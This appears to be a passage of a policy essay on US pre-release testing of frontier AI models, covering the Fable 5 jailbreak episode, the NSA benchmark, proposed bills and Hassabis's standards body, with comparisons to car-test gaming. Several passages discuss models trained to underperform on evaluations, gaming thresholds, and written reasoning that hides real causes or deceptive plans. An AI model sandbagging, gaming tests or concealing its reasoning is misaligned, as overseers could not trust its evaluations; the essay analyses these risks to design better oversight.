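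The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but it received only verbal evidence. The company says the method essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. The government published no technical findings, so this account comes from Anthropic, which has the most reason to minimise the problem.

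Sexton reports that another company discovered the jailbreak and alerted officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. In those evaluations, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities.

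The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that Anthropic had to negotiate privately with the White House, and that Fable 5 returned with tighter guardrails and routed more requests to weaker models. According to Sexton, the administration did not explain why it lifted the controls or what had made the model safe.

### Guessing at the standard

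Suppose a developer wants to release a similar model without suffering the same fate. It could infer at least three standards from the case:

- If no jailbreak may exist at all, Anthropic doubts that any company can comply.
- If no universal jailbreak may be known, Fable 5 seems to have complied before the directive arrived.
- If a model may not help attackers more than its rivals already do, the developer needs a careful comparison with models such as GPT-5.5.

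These standards would lead to different training. A developer that feared the strictest one might train its model to refuse most requests about software flaws. The reported jailbreak resembled ordinary repair work, so the refusals would also affect programmers trying to fix their own code. A developer that expected the comparative standard could allow such requests and refuse only when asked for help that no other model gives.

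Even if the agencies had finished the NSA's benchmark by June, developers could not have relied on it to predict whether the Commerce Department would act. The benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas the dispute over Fable 5 was about how easily users could get around the model's safeguards.

Customers face some of the same uncertainty. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Without such controls, a company with staff in several countries could lose access to a model overnight because it cannot show who is using it.

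### The framework that nobody has published

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian tportal article relaying Axios's reporting, says that developers and researchers who need the criteria and methods can get them. Companies wanted to know well in advance whether their future models would be covered and what security obligations they would have to meet before release.

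Access to this information has been uneven. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details, presumably of the final version, before a White House briefing in early August. A developer that was not invited to the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms.

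The NSA has a central role in the testing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in late August that the agency's deputy director would not identify the participating companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". CBS News notes that neither the companies nor the government is required to publish the results or reveal who took part.

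The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access that let it test Fable 5 before launch.

Companies that signed the White House accord have agreed on deadlines for its separate system of internal controls. CNA reported after a December 3 meeting that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027.

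### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants to replace voluntary access with a legal duty. He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

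The bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range than the June order's benchmark covers.

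The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. In general, the developer could then deploy the model only if it implemented the NSA's recommendations. If the government failed to complete the review in time, the developer could deploy the model anyway. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer saying the bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation".

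The bill would create a mandatory test with no fixed passing score. A developer would pass by doing what the NSA recommended. The NSA might recommend training the model to refuse requests for code that attacks power stations, which would change the model itself. It might instead recommend delaying general release until electricity companies had repaired certain flaws, which would give defenders more time but leave the model unchanged.

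The definition of "substantial modification" would determine how often developers needed a review. Suppose five developers each submit a new or modified model every two months. The NSA would receive 30 models a year. If each review took 30 days, the agency would have about two and a half models under review on an average day, or about five if each took 60. A narrow definition would reduce the number of reviews but could let a developer add hacking ability through a series of updates that each seemed minor.

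The missed-deadline rule protects developers from indefinite delay, as a similar rule does in OpenAI's proposal. Khan's criticism of that proposal also applies here, since a heavy workload would make reviewers more likely to miss the deadline and leave developers less constrained. The deadline matters more under Gottheimer's bill because the NSA's recommendations would be binding unless it missed the deadline.

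The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Gottheimer could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when his party will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for giving the government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

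### The Senate's power to block

Senators were discussing a different approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and other people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

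Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill. They had not published a text and were still debating how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would override state AI laws. Thune and Cruz will be in the minority from January, so the terms may change.

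Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer must wait to release a model until the NSA finishes its review or runs out of time, whereas a power to block, on its own, would let the release go ahead unless the government acted to stop it. That power would be suitable when officials learn of a danger late, but they would need to know enough about the model to act before customers had it.

### What a secret benchmark does to training

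The NSA's benchmark can serve as a held-out test as long as its questions stay secret. A high score on it is then better evidence of a model's hacking ability than the same score on a public benchmark. A plan by Demis Hassabis also includes the idea of a held-out test.

The secrecy also keeps developers from using the standard to tune a model to finish just below the threshold, but it withholds information they could use to prepare better safeguards. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know beforehand whether a model is covered, and that classified criteria don't go through the public comment usually required for federal standards. A developer might discover only after months of training that its model needs stronger protection against theft.

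Developers can still learn about the secret threshold by having their models tested. The order allows officials to share assessments with them "as appropriate", and developers may ask about models that are still in training. Suppose a developer has saved 16 checkpoints, each better at hacking than the last, and knows that the final one is covered. If officials would answer yes or no about any checkpoint, the developer could find the first covered one with four questions, because each answer would halve the number of candidates. It could then run its own hacking tests on that checkpoint and the one before it, and use the scores to estimate the threshold.

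Under the voluntary framework, a developer has only a weak reason to keep a model below the threshold, since a covered model mainly gets an invitation to share it. A mandatory review that could delay a launch by 60 days would strengthen that reason. The developer could remove hacking material from the training data, which might make the model less dangerous. It could also train the model to perform badly on tasks that resemble an evaluation, without making it any less dangerous. Officials could make the threshold harder to find by limiting the number of inquiries or changing the test between them.

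Testing a model on the developer's computers could expose the NSA's questions, because the developer's logs may record all of them. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The NSA could run the model on its own machines instead, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights and trust the agency to guard them.

Mandatory recommendations would reveal more to a developer than a yes or no would. If the NSA told a developer to stop its model from helping with attacks on water systems, the developer would know what to train for even if the test questions stayed secret. The NSA would then need new questions about water systems and other targets to find out how broadly the model refused.

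The government could publish the threshold at which a model becomes covered and still keep the test secret. For example, it might announce that a model is covered once it can break into a typical company network unaided, but not release the practice networks used to test this. Developers could then plan their security and launch dates, and outside experts could debate whether the threshold is sensible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on institutional faith. Much the same objection applies to a secret government finding that a model is safe to release, since outsiders would have to take it on trust.

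### Discretion, politics and staff

The Cato Institute calls the present arrangement a "licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is in some ways worse than formal licensing. A statutory regulator would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, whereas the White House can use any available legal tool. Cato also infers from the Fable 5 case that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch, so the case is weak evidence for that inference and instead suggests that taking part offers little protection.

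Sexton agrees with much of this diagnosis but wants mandatory vetting, with decisions that are time-limited, reversible and as transparent as possible. Cato considers an approval process like the FDA's undesirable, but it also wants Congress to set clear criteria and limit officials' powers. They disagree mainly over whether every frontier model should need a review before release.

Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that technical decisions inevitably become political once a developer needs permission. He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department and asks how it would have gone if the government could easily have held up all the company's models. Sexton replies that the White House already has such a veto in practice. That is a good argument for limiting the veto, but it does not show that a new approval power would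 be safe from abuse.

Gottheimer's choice of the NSA as reviewer strengthens the political objection. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key designation of the company, while an appeals court upheld another. Under the bill, Anthropic's next release could depend on recommendations from an agency within the department it had been fighting in court.

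The FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organisations, which would put some distance between the reviewers and the White House. But Sexton notes that developers would pay these organisations, that the organisations would find it harder to obtain classified information, and that the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to block a release.

Castro also warns of delay, citing safety reviews of new aircraft that take five to nine years. Gottheimer's 60-day limit largely answers this concern, but it doesn't address Castro's point that attackers could download a capable foreign model instead. A companion bill would ban Chinese models from federal systems, but criminals could still use them elsewhere. Ropes & Gray observes that foreign developers may also be reluctant to submit their models to an American intelligence agency.

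Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. The NSA has cleared staff and long experience with computer attacks, but judging whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires different expertise. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, the amount in a House discussion draft released in June. Castro also supports a larger budget for CAISI but opposes making its approval a condition of release.

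## Demis Hassabis's proposal for a standards body with a pass mark

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an expert body to test the most capable AI models. The body would eventually keep models that fail its tests off the American market, and in time it would test them with questions their developers had not seen. He published the plan on July 14, 2026, two weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5.

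### An industry-funded tester under federal oversight

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis models his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. AI companies would provide most of its funding, because testing requires expensive experts and a lot of computing power. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wants independent members to hold most of the board seats and hoped to have the body working before the end of 2026.

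The body would choose benchmarks and set thresholds on them. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details, secure their systems, vet key staff and pay for safety research. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

At first, frontier labs would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the testing procedure had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other serious dangers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the risks became severe enough.

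Hassabis doesn't specify the pass mark. He also doesn't say whether a model with dangerous abilities could pass if it had good safeguards, and certification's effect on training depends heavily on the answer.

### From a White House draft to a private body

Three days after the essay appeared, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. A new agency would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and AI companies would help set its safety standards. It was unclear which tests the agency would run, who would pay for it, or what the SEC would do. Trump had not yet reviewed the plan.

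Hassabis's essay won praise from Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk, but the government's version soon stalled. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described a draft order that officials had circulated internally. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the White House was also considering a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

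*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang raised objections with Trump. They worried about who would serve on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to create the body. Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, which relays Politico's reporting, cites a White House official who says Zuckerberg opposed the proposal and another person who says he only wanted appointees who shared Trump's approach to AI.

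OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then went ahead without the government. They planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for pre-release testing, incident reports and outside auditors. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the authority would set benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation, but that its planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round.

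The authority seems not to have launched by early December. Without a legal mandate, it could criticise a model but not keep it off the market. The White House accord of September 29 has no pass mark either. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists the accord's four commitments as internal controls, a team to implement them, an external auditor and a board committee.

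### Scores that confer status and scores that permit release

Under Hassabis's proposal, high scores on the benchmarks that define the frontier would earn a designation that he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". The tests that decide release would reward either low measured danger or good safeguards.

These incentives can conflict, because some abilities count towards both. A benchmark of general ability would probably include programming, and a model that is good at programming is usually better at finding software flaws. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data with little effect on the model's mathematics, but would struggle to remove hacking skill without making the model worse at programming.

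If passing required low hacking ability, the best programming models would fail. The body would therefore face strong pressure to judge safeguards instead, such as whether the model refuses to attack a stranger's network. Much of the release decision would then depend on a test of required behaviour.

### A developer on either side of the threshold

Suppose a model counts as frontier-class if it scores at least 70 percent on a 500-question benchmark. One developer's model would get 69 percent right in the long run, and another's would get 71 percent. The weaker model has about a one-in-three probability of reaching the threshold by chance, and the stronger one has a slightly smaller probability of missing it.

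Suppose each developer has three equally good versions, tests them all and releases the one whose result it prefers. If the errors are independent, the first developer has about a 70 percent chance of finding a version that qualifies, and the second has about a 65 percent chance of finding one that doesn't. Either developer can probably get the status it wants without changing what its models can do.

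The first developer might want the title to attract investors, and it has little to lose by holding it while the review is voluntary. The second might sell a cheap coding assistant to customers who don't care about prestige. Once passing the review became compulsory, the second developer would have a reason to keep its model's score at 69 percent, as it would under a mandatory NSA review. It could do this by stopping training early or teaching the model to get benchmark questions wrong.

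The body could count the highest score among all the versions a developer has tested, which would require access to the developer's test records. This would stop the second developer's trick and make the first one's easier, but an unnecessary review does less harm than a missed one. Developers far above the threshold, such as Google, could not plausibly use the second developer's trick to avoid review.

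Benchmarks can identify a capable model that a compute threshold would miss because it was trained with little compute. But a developer has no scores before training begins, so benchmarks can't be used to decide how much security the project needs at the start. Hassabis would also update the thresholds as AI improves, and raising them would exempt some models that previously needed a review.

### Readable reasoning, watermarks and deception

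Hassabis suggests that the tests could also check for several good practices, such as a model generating "human-readable output tokens" (fragments of text) that show its reasoning. A developer could satisfy this by training the model to write out its steps in plain English. Evaluators want to learn from those steps why the model gave its answer, but the steps may be readable without showing the reason.

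A purchasing assistant might always pick the first supplier on a list but explain its choice by price and delivery time. An evaluator could test for this by reordering the list. If the choice changes and the explanation still doesn't mention the order, the written reasoning has left out the real cause. This test is much closer to what evaluators need than a check that the reasoning is readable. Requiring readable reasoning would still have some value, because it would exclude models that reason only in internal numbers.

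Watermarks are easier to test. A digital watermark is a hidden pattern that software can detect in an AI-generated image. The body could generate a thousand images and count how many the detector recognises, but people usually see AI-generated images after someone has cropped, compressed or photographed them. If the body made those changes before running the detector, a developer that trained its watermark to survive them would also make it more useful to the public.

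The watermark on an open model is less secure, because someone who runs the model may be able to remove the step that adds it. A missing watermark also wouldn't prove that a picture was genuine, since image generators below the frontier threshold wouldn't have to add one.

To test for deception, an evaluator might give a model an impossible programming task and see whether it admits failure. But a developer could train the model on thousands of such tasks. The model might then learn to report failure honestly in general, or only on tasks like those it practised. Finding no sign of deception is therefore weak evidence that the model is honest, unless the standards body tries situations the developer did not anticipate.

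A requirement to show no deception could also undermine the requirement for readable reasoning. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning contains a plan to mislead, the model may stop writing down such plans but still act on them, and evaluators would lose a way to catch it. A body that imposed both requirements would do better to judge deception mainly by the model's actions and to ask developers whether they had trained on the reasoning.

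### What developers learn by helping to write the tests

Hassabis expects overfitting and proposes updating the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. The body would drop benchmarks that are outdated or on which the leading models all score near the top. It would initially develop its tests in consultation with the labs and eventually write its own held-out tests.

How well quarterly updates protect against leaked questions depends on how many questions the body replaces. If it replaced a tenth of them each quarter, about two-thirds of the originals would remain after a year (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Replacing all of them each quarter would make a leaked question useless within three months. But the body would have to keep each new test as difficult as the last, or an unchanged model might pass in March and fail in April.

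The first phase would reveal more than the test questions. Staff who help design a hacking test learn what kinds of network it uses, which tools the model gets, how long the model has, and what the scoring program counts as success. Most of that knowledge would still apply after the test was updated. A developer could build thousands of similar networks and train its model to give up on them, which would lower the model's measured danger without removing its hacking skill.

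Developers could also bias a test in their favor by contributing questions that their own models already handle. Suppose one developer supplies 50 of the 200 questions in a refusal test. If its model handles all 50 correctly and 80 percent of the other 150, it scores 85 percent, five points more than it would score on the other questions alone. Leaving a developer's own questions out of its score would remove this advantage.

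There are still good reasons to consult developers. They know how their models fail and how to get the best performance from them, and a new body would have few experienced staff. The body could take developers' advice on methods and known failures but write the final questions itself.

The order of the steps is a bigger weakness. Hassabis thinks compulsory testing could follow "quickly", but gives no date for the held-out tests. Some developers might therefore have to pass a test they helped to write. Rising scores in the voluntary phase would not show that the tests were working, because overfitting would also raise scores.

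It would be safer for the body to start by comparing each model's scores on the shared test and an equally difficult held-out test. Suppose a model refuses 96 percent of dangerous requests on the shared test but only 78 percent on the held-out one. Most of the 18-point gap is probably overfitting, which researchers have also found on some public benchmarks. Once the body had measured such gaps and based its decisions on the held-out score, it could make passing compulsory.

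### Who would control the body

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis would address this risk by giving the board an independent majority. FINRA has a similar rule, but the Council notes a persistent concern that public members develop conflicts of interest too.

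The Council would allow only money from outside the industry to pay for defining "safe" and "tested". AI companies would instead fund shared testing equipment. This would still serve much of Hassabis's purpose in seeking their money, since computing is a large part of the cost. However, someone else would have to pay the experts who write the standards.

FINRA is also an imperfect model. More than 3,000 firms help fund it, while Khan counted only about five frontier developers. If they split the cost equally, each would provide about a fifth of the budget, and any of them could threaten to leave during the voluntary phase. Antena 3 also notes that FINRA does little to approve new investment products, so its example supports the legal structure better than the idea that such a body could judge finished products.

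Hassabis partly answers the charge that the largest labs would control their competitors. Start-ups below the threshold would be exempt, any organisation could become a Frontier Lab by meeting the benchmarks, and open-source developers would have seats on the board. These provisions would give less protection to a company like Meta, which could be large enough to need approval but have little part in writing the tests.

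Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for testing before release, supports the plan if it is transparent and independent. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he says it is essential that government and large technology companies do not make these decisions alone. The body would be only partly transparent if it published its pass marks but kept its questions secret.

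The proposal would make approval more predictable. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, argues that the body would have tested Fable 5 against a published procedure and handled later flaws through a managed process. The Fable 5 shutdown could still have happened, because the Commerce Department would have kept its export-control powers.

### Developers outside the United States

Hassabis would apply the rules to every frontier-class model, wherever it was made and whether or not its weights are public. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that access to the American market is the only reason he gives for foreign developers to submit. That incentive is strong for a company that sells to American businesses but weak for one that releases its weights for free. Users could download such a model from a foreign site, and nobody could recall it.

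This gap is serious by Hassabis's own account. He told Axios that within 18 months open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control. A legal requirement could still stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested model, but this would limit commercial use more than criminal use.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, says international standards bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. But penalties would probably make a body based in Washington less welcome abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even American allies to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. TechCentral says South Africa would have no voice in deciding which models reached the country.

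Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point for shared international standards. Some foreign developers have already accepted outside testing in principle. In November 2026, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere joined OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments in a declaration that commits companies to some independent testing and common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. It is unclear how anyone will enforce those commitments, and Google and the US and Chinese governments had not signed.

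## What published tests did to cars and to schools

Hassabis expects AI developers to overfit to tests they know in advance. Carmakers and schools have worked under such tests for decades. In both fields, researchers have compared results on those tests with results from the side of the car that wasn't tested, from the open road, or from low-stakes exams.

### A crash test on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, crash-tests new vehicles and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It can't keep a car off the market, but it publishes the ratings and gives awards that carmakers like to advertise. Carmakers know the test procedure and can run it themselves.

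By 2012, nearly every new model earned a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40 percent of the vehicle's width hits a barrier. Drivers were still dying in crashes where only a front corner struck a tree, a pole or another car, so IIHS introduced the small-overlap test. In this test, a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The impact largely bypasses the car's main front structure, so the passenger compartment absorbs much more of it. About 10 percent of the first vehicles tested were rated good and 40 percent poor.

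Carmakers responded quickly, and by mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of engineers running the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings.

| Vehicle | Front structure looked the same on both sides | Passenger-side result |
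|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good |
| Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor |

In the RAV4, the crash pushed the structure 13 inches farther into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side, and the door opened. The RAV4's driver-side rating had risen from poor in 2013 to good for the 2015 model, but Toyota had not made the same improvements for the passenger, according to the press report *Risks Higher for Front-Seat Passengers in Some S.U.V. Crashes, Tests Show*. The Rogue had 10 inches more intrusion on the passenger side, and the pillar that holds its door hinges tore off.

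The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical with their bumper covers off, but they also had substantially more intrusion into the cabin on the passenger side. IIHS thinks the manufacturers probably used a stronger material, or a few extra millimetres of it, on the driver's side only. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, concluded that the greater intrusion on the passenger side was the main reason the two sides' ratings differed.

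Some of the differences had more innocent causes. Those in the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation between tests. The mountings for the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's side of any car. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner, because many cars on the road carry only a driver.

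The best evidence that designs followed the test is a spot check in which IIHS also ran its older 40-percent test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4. Both cars did well. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and testers in countries that drive on the left run that kind of test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so nobody had tested both sides in that kind of crash, and the RAV4 failed to protect its passenger in it.

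IIHS began rating the passenger side in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), and none had the weak structure that the worst SUVs had shown. Midsize cars and SUVs are different classes of vehicle, but five of seven newly tested small SUVs also earned good ratings in April 2018, as the trade magazine FenderBender (2018) reported. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested rated good on both sides.

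### Counting the lives saved

The driver's side did become safer. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, calculated the death rate among drivers in frontal crashes reported to the police, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The reduction was 11 percent for vehicles rated acceptable and 5 percent for those rated marginal, though the 5 percent reduction could be due to chance.

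Those figures cover every kind of frontal crash, because federal records do not identify small-overlap crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) notes that the effect is probably much larger in the crashes the test imitates. When the test began, small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of cars rated good in the older test. If they also caused a quarter of the deaths, and the whole benefit came from preventing deaths in these crashes, the risk of dying in them would have fallen by about half. However, cars with good small-overlap ratings tend to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

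IIHS (2026) estimates that its front, side and roof tests together saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The institute was assessing its own work, and it based the figure on how many people would have died if the share of vehicles with good ratings had never risen. Carmakers would surely have made some of the improvements anyway, but even a small fraction of that number would be a large benefit from a test that everyone could prepare for.

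The same pattern appeared in the back seat. In 2022, IIHS added a dummy behind the driver to its 40-percent test and crashed 15 small SUVs, all of which had earned good ratings without the rear dummy. IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022) reports that only two kept a good rating and nine were rated poor. In vehicles from 2007 onwards, a belted person in the back is 46 percent more likely to be fatally injured than one in the front. The back seat used to be safer in the crashes this test imitates, but carmakers then strengthened the cabin and gave the front seats better belts and airbags, which they often left out of the back.

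### Twenty minutes on rollers

In 2009 the European Union set limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. The official figure came from a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. A technician drove the car on rollers for just under 20 minutes, following a fixed second-by-second sequence of speeds that every carmaker knew. A fixed cycle makes results repeatable, so a regulator can compare a Fiat tested in Turin with a Volvo tested in Gothenburg.

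In *From Laboratory to Road*, Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019) compared these official figures with fuel use on the road, using data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries from drivers' online fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine tests. In 2001, cars emitted about 8 percent more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2017 the gap was 39 percent. Over that period, the official average for new cars fell by 30 percent, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. The estimated average on the road fell by only 10 percent, from 182 to 163, which in grams was a little over a third of the official reduction.

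Drivers who keep fuel logs may not be typical, but that bias would have to grow every year to produce the widening gap between tested and actual fuel use. The gap also widened in all the sources. Changes in driving habits and biofuels could not account for it either. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model, which is when engineers have the most freedom to design for the test.

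Much of the tuning was lawful. Before the test, a carmaker measured how strongly air and tyres slow the car down, and the laboratory set the rollers to match. Independent testers got higher resistance values than carmakers did, and one analysis attributed more than a third of the gap between test and road results to this difference alone. Another attributed more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory procedure. These shares overlap, so they can't be added. Air conditioning stayed off during the test. Systems that stop the engine when the car is stationary saved more fuel in the test than on the road, because the car stood still for nearly a quarter of the test cycle.

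An engine that shuts off at traffic lights saves some fuel in city driving, whereas a favourable resistance value changes only the measurement and saves no fuel.

Buyers might not have objected much if they had known about the gaming. Tietge and colleagues put the unexpected fuel cost at about €400 a year for each new car. But in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found in simulations that buyers were generally better off, because gaming the test was cheaper than building a more efficient car and carmakers passed on some of the saving through lower prices. The extra emissions harmed the public. Customers therefore can't be relied on to police a test that exists to protect other people.

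In 2017 the EU started replacing the old test cycle with a more realistic one, and the gap shrank sharply, then began to grow again. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group behind these studies, said in a press release that official emissions figures for combustion and hybrid cars registered in Germany fell by 7.3 percent between 2018 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by 2.3 percent. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, used data from the fuel meters that new cars must now carry, and put the gap at 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023.

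Plug-in hybrids did far worse, emitting about five times their official values in 2023. The new test greatly overestimates how much people drive these cars on battery power. A carmaker could therefore earn an excellent score by selling plug-in hybrids, without tuning them specially for the test.

### Volkswagen's software looks for the test

Volkswagen went beyond lawful tuning. Its diesel engines could meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, only by running their exhaust controls in a way that hurt the car's performance and increased its maintenance needs. Its engineers wrote software that monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car's wheels turn on rollers but the steering wheel hardly moves. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the exhaust controls in full. On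 the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them in ordinary traffic. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after American regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

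The Volkswagen scandal made other carmakers' laboratory results look suspect. The Christian Science Monitor's *Not just VW* described an early version of Reynaert and Sallee's work as suggesting that virtually every company selling diesels in Europe had cheated. That claim goes too far, because a gap between laboratory and road results can also come from lawful tuning. To show deception, investigators needed the software or an admission.

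Europe has since phased in a road test for nitrogen oxides, which became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019. A technician drives the car in traffic with portable instruments attached, so a carmaker can no longer pass by using software that runs the exhaust controls fully only on laboratory rollers. European diesels from the years just before the rule often emitted several times the limit on the road, and those approved under it emit far less. The test still limits conditions such as temperature and driving style, so a carmaker can know which conditions it will not cover.

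### Two exams in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. Pupils in certain grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a year, and the district put schools with too many low scores on probation. Pupils also took an Illinois state exam, whose results mattered much less for them and their teachers.

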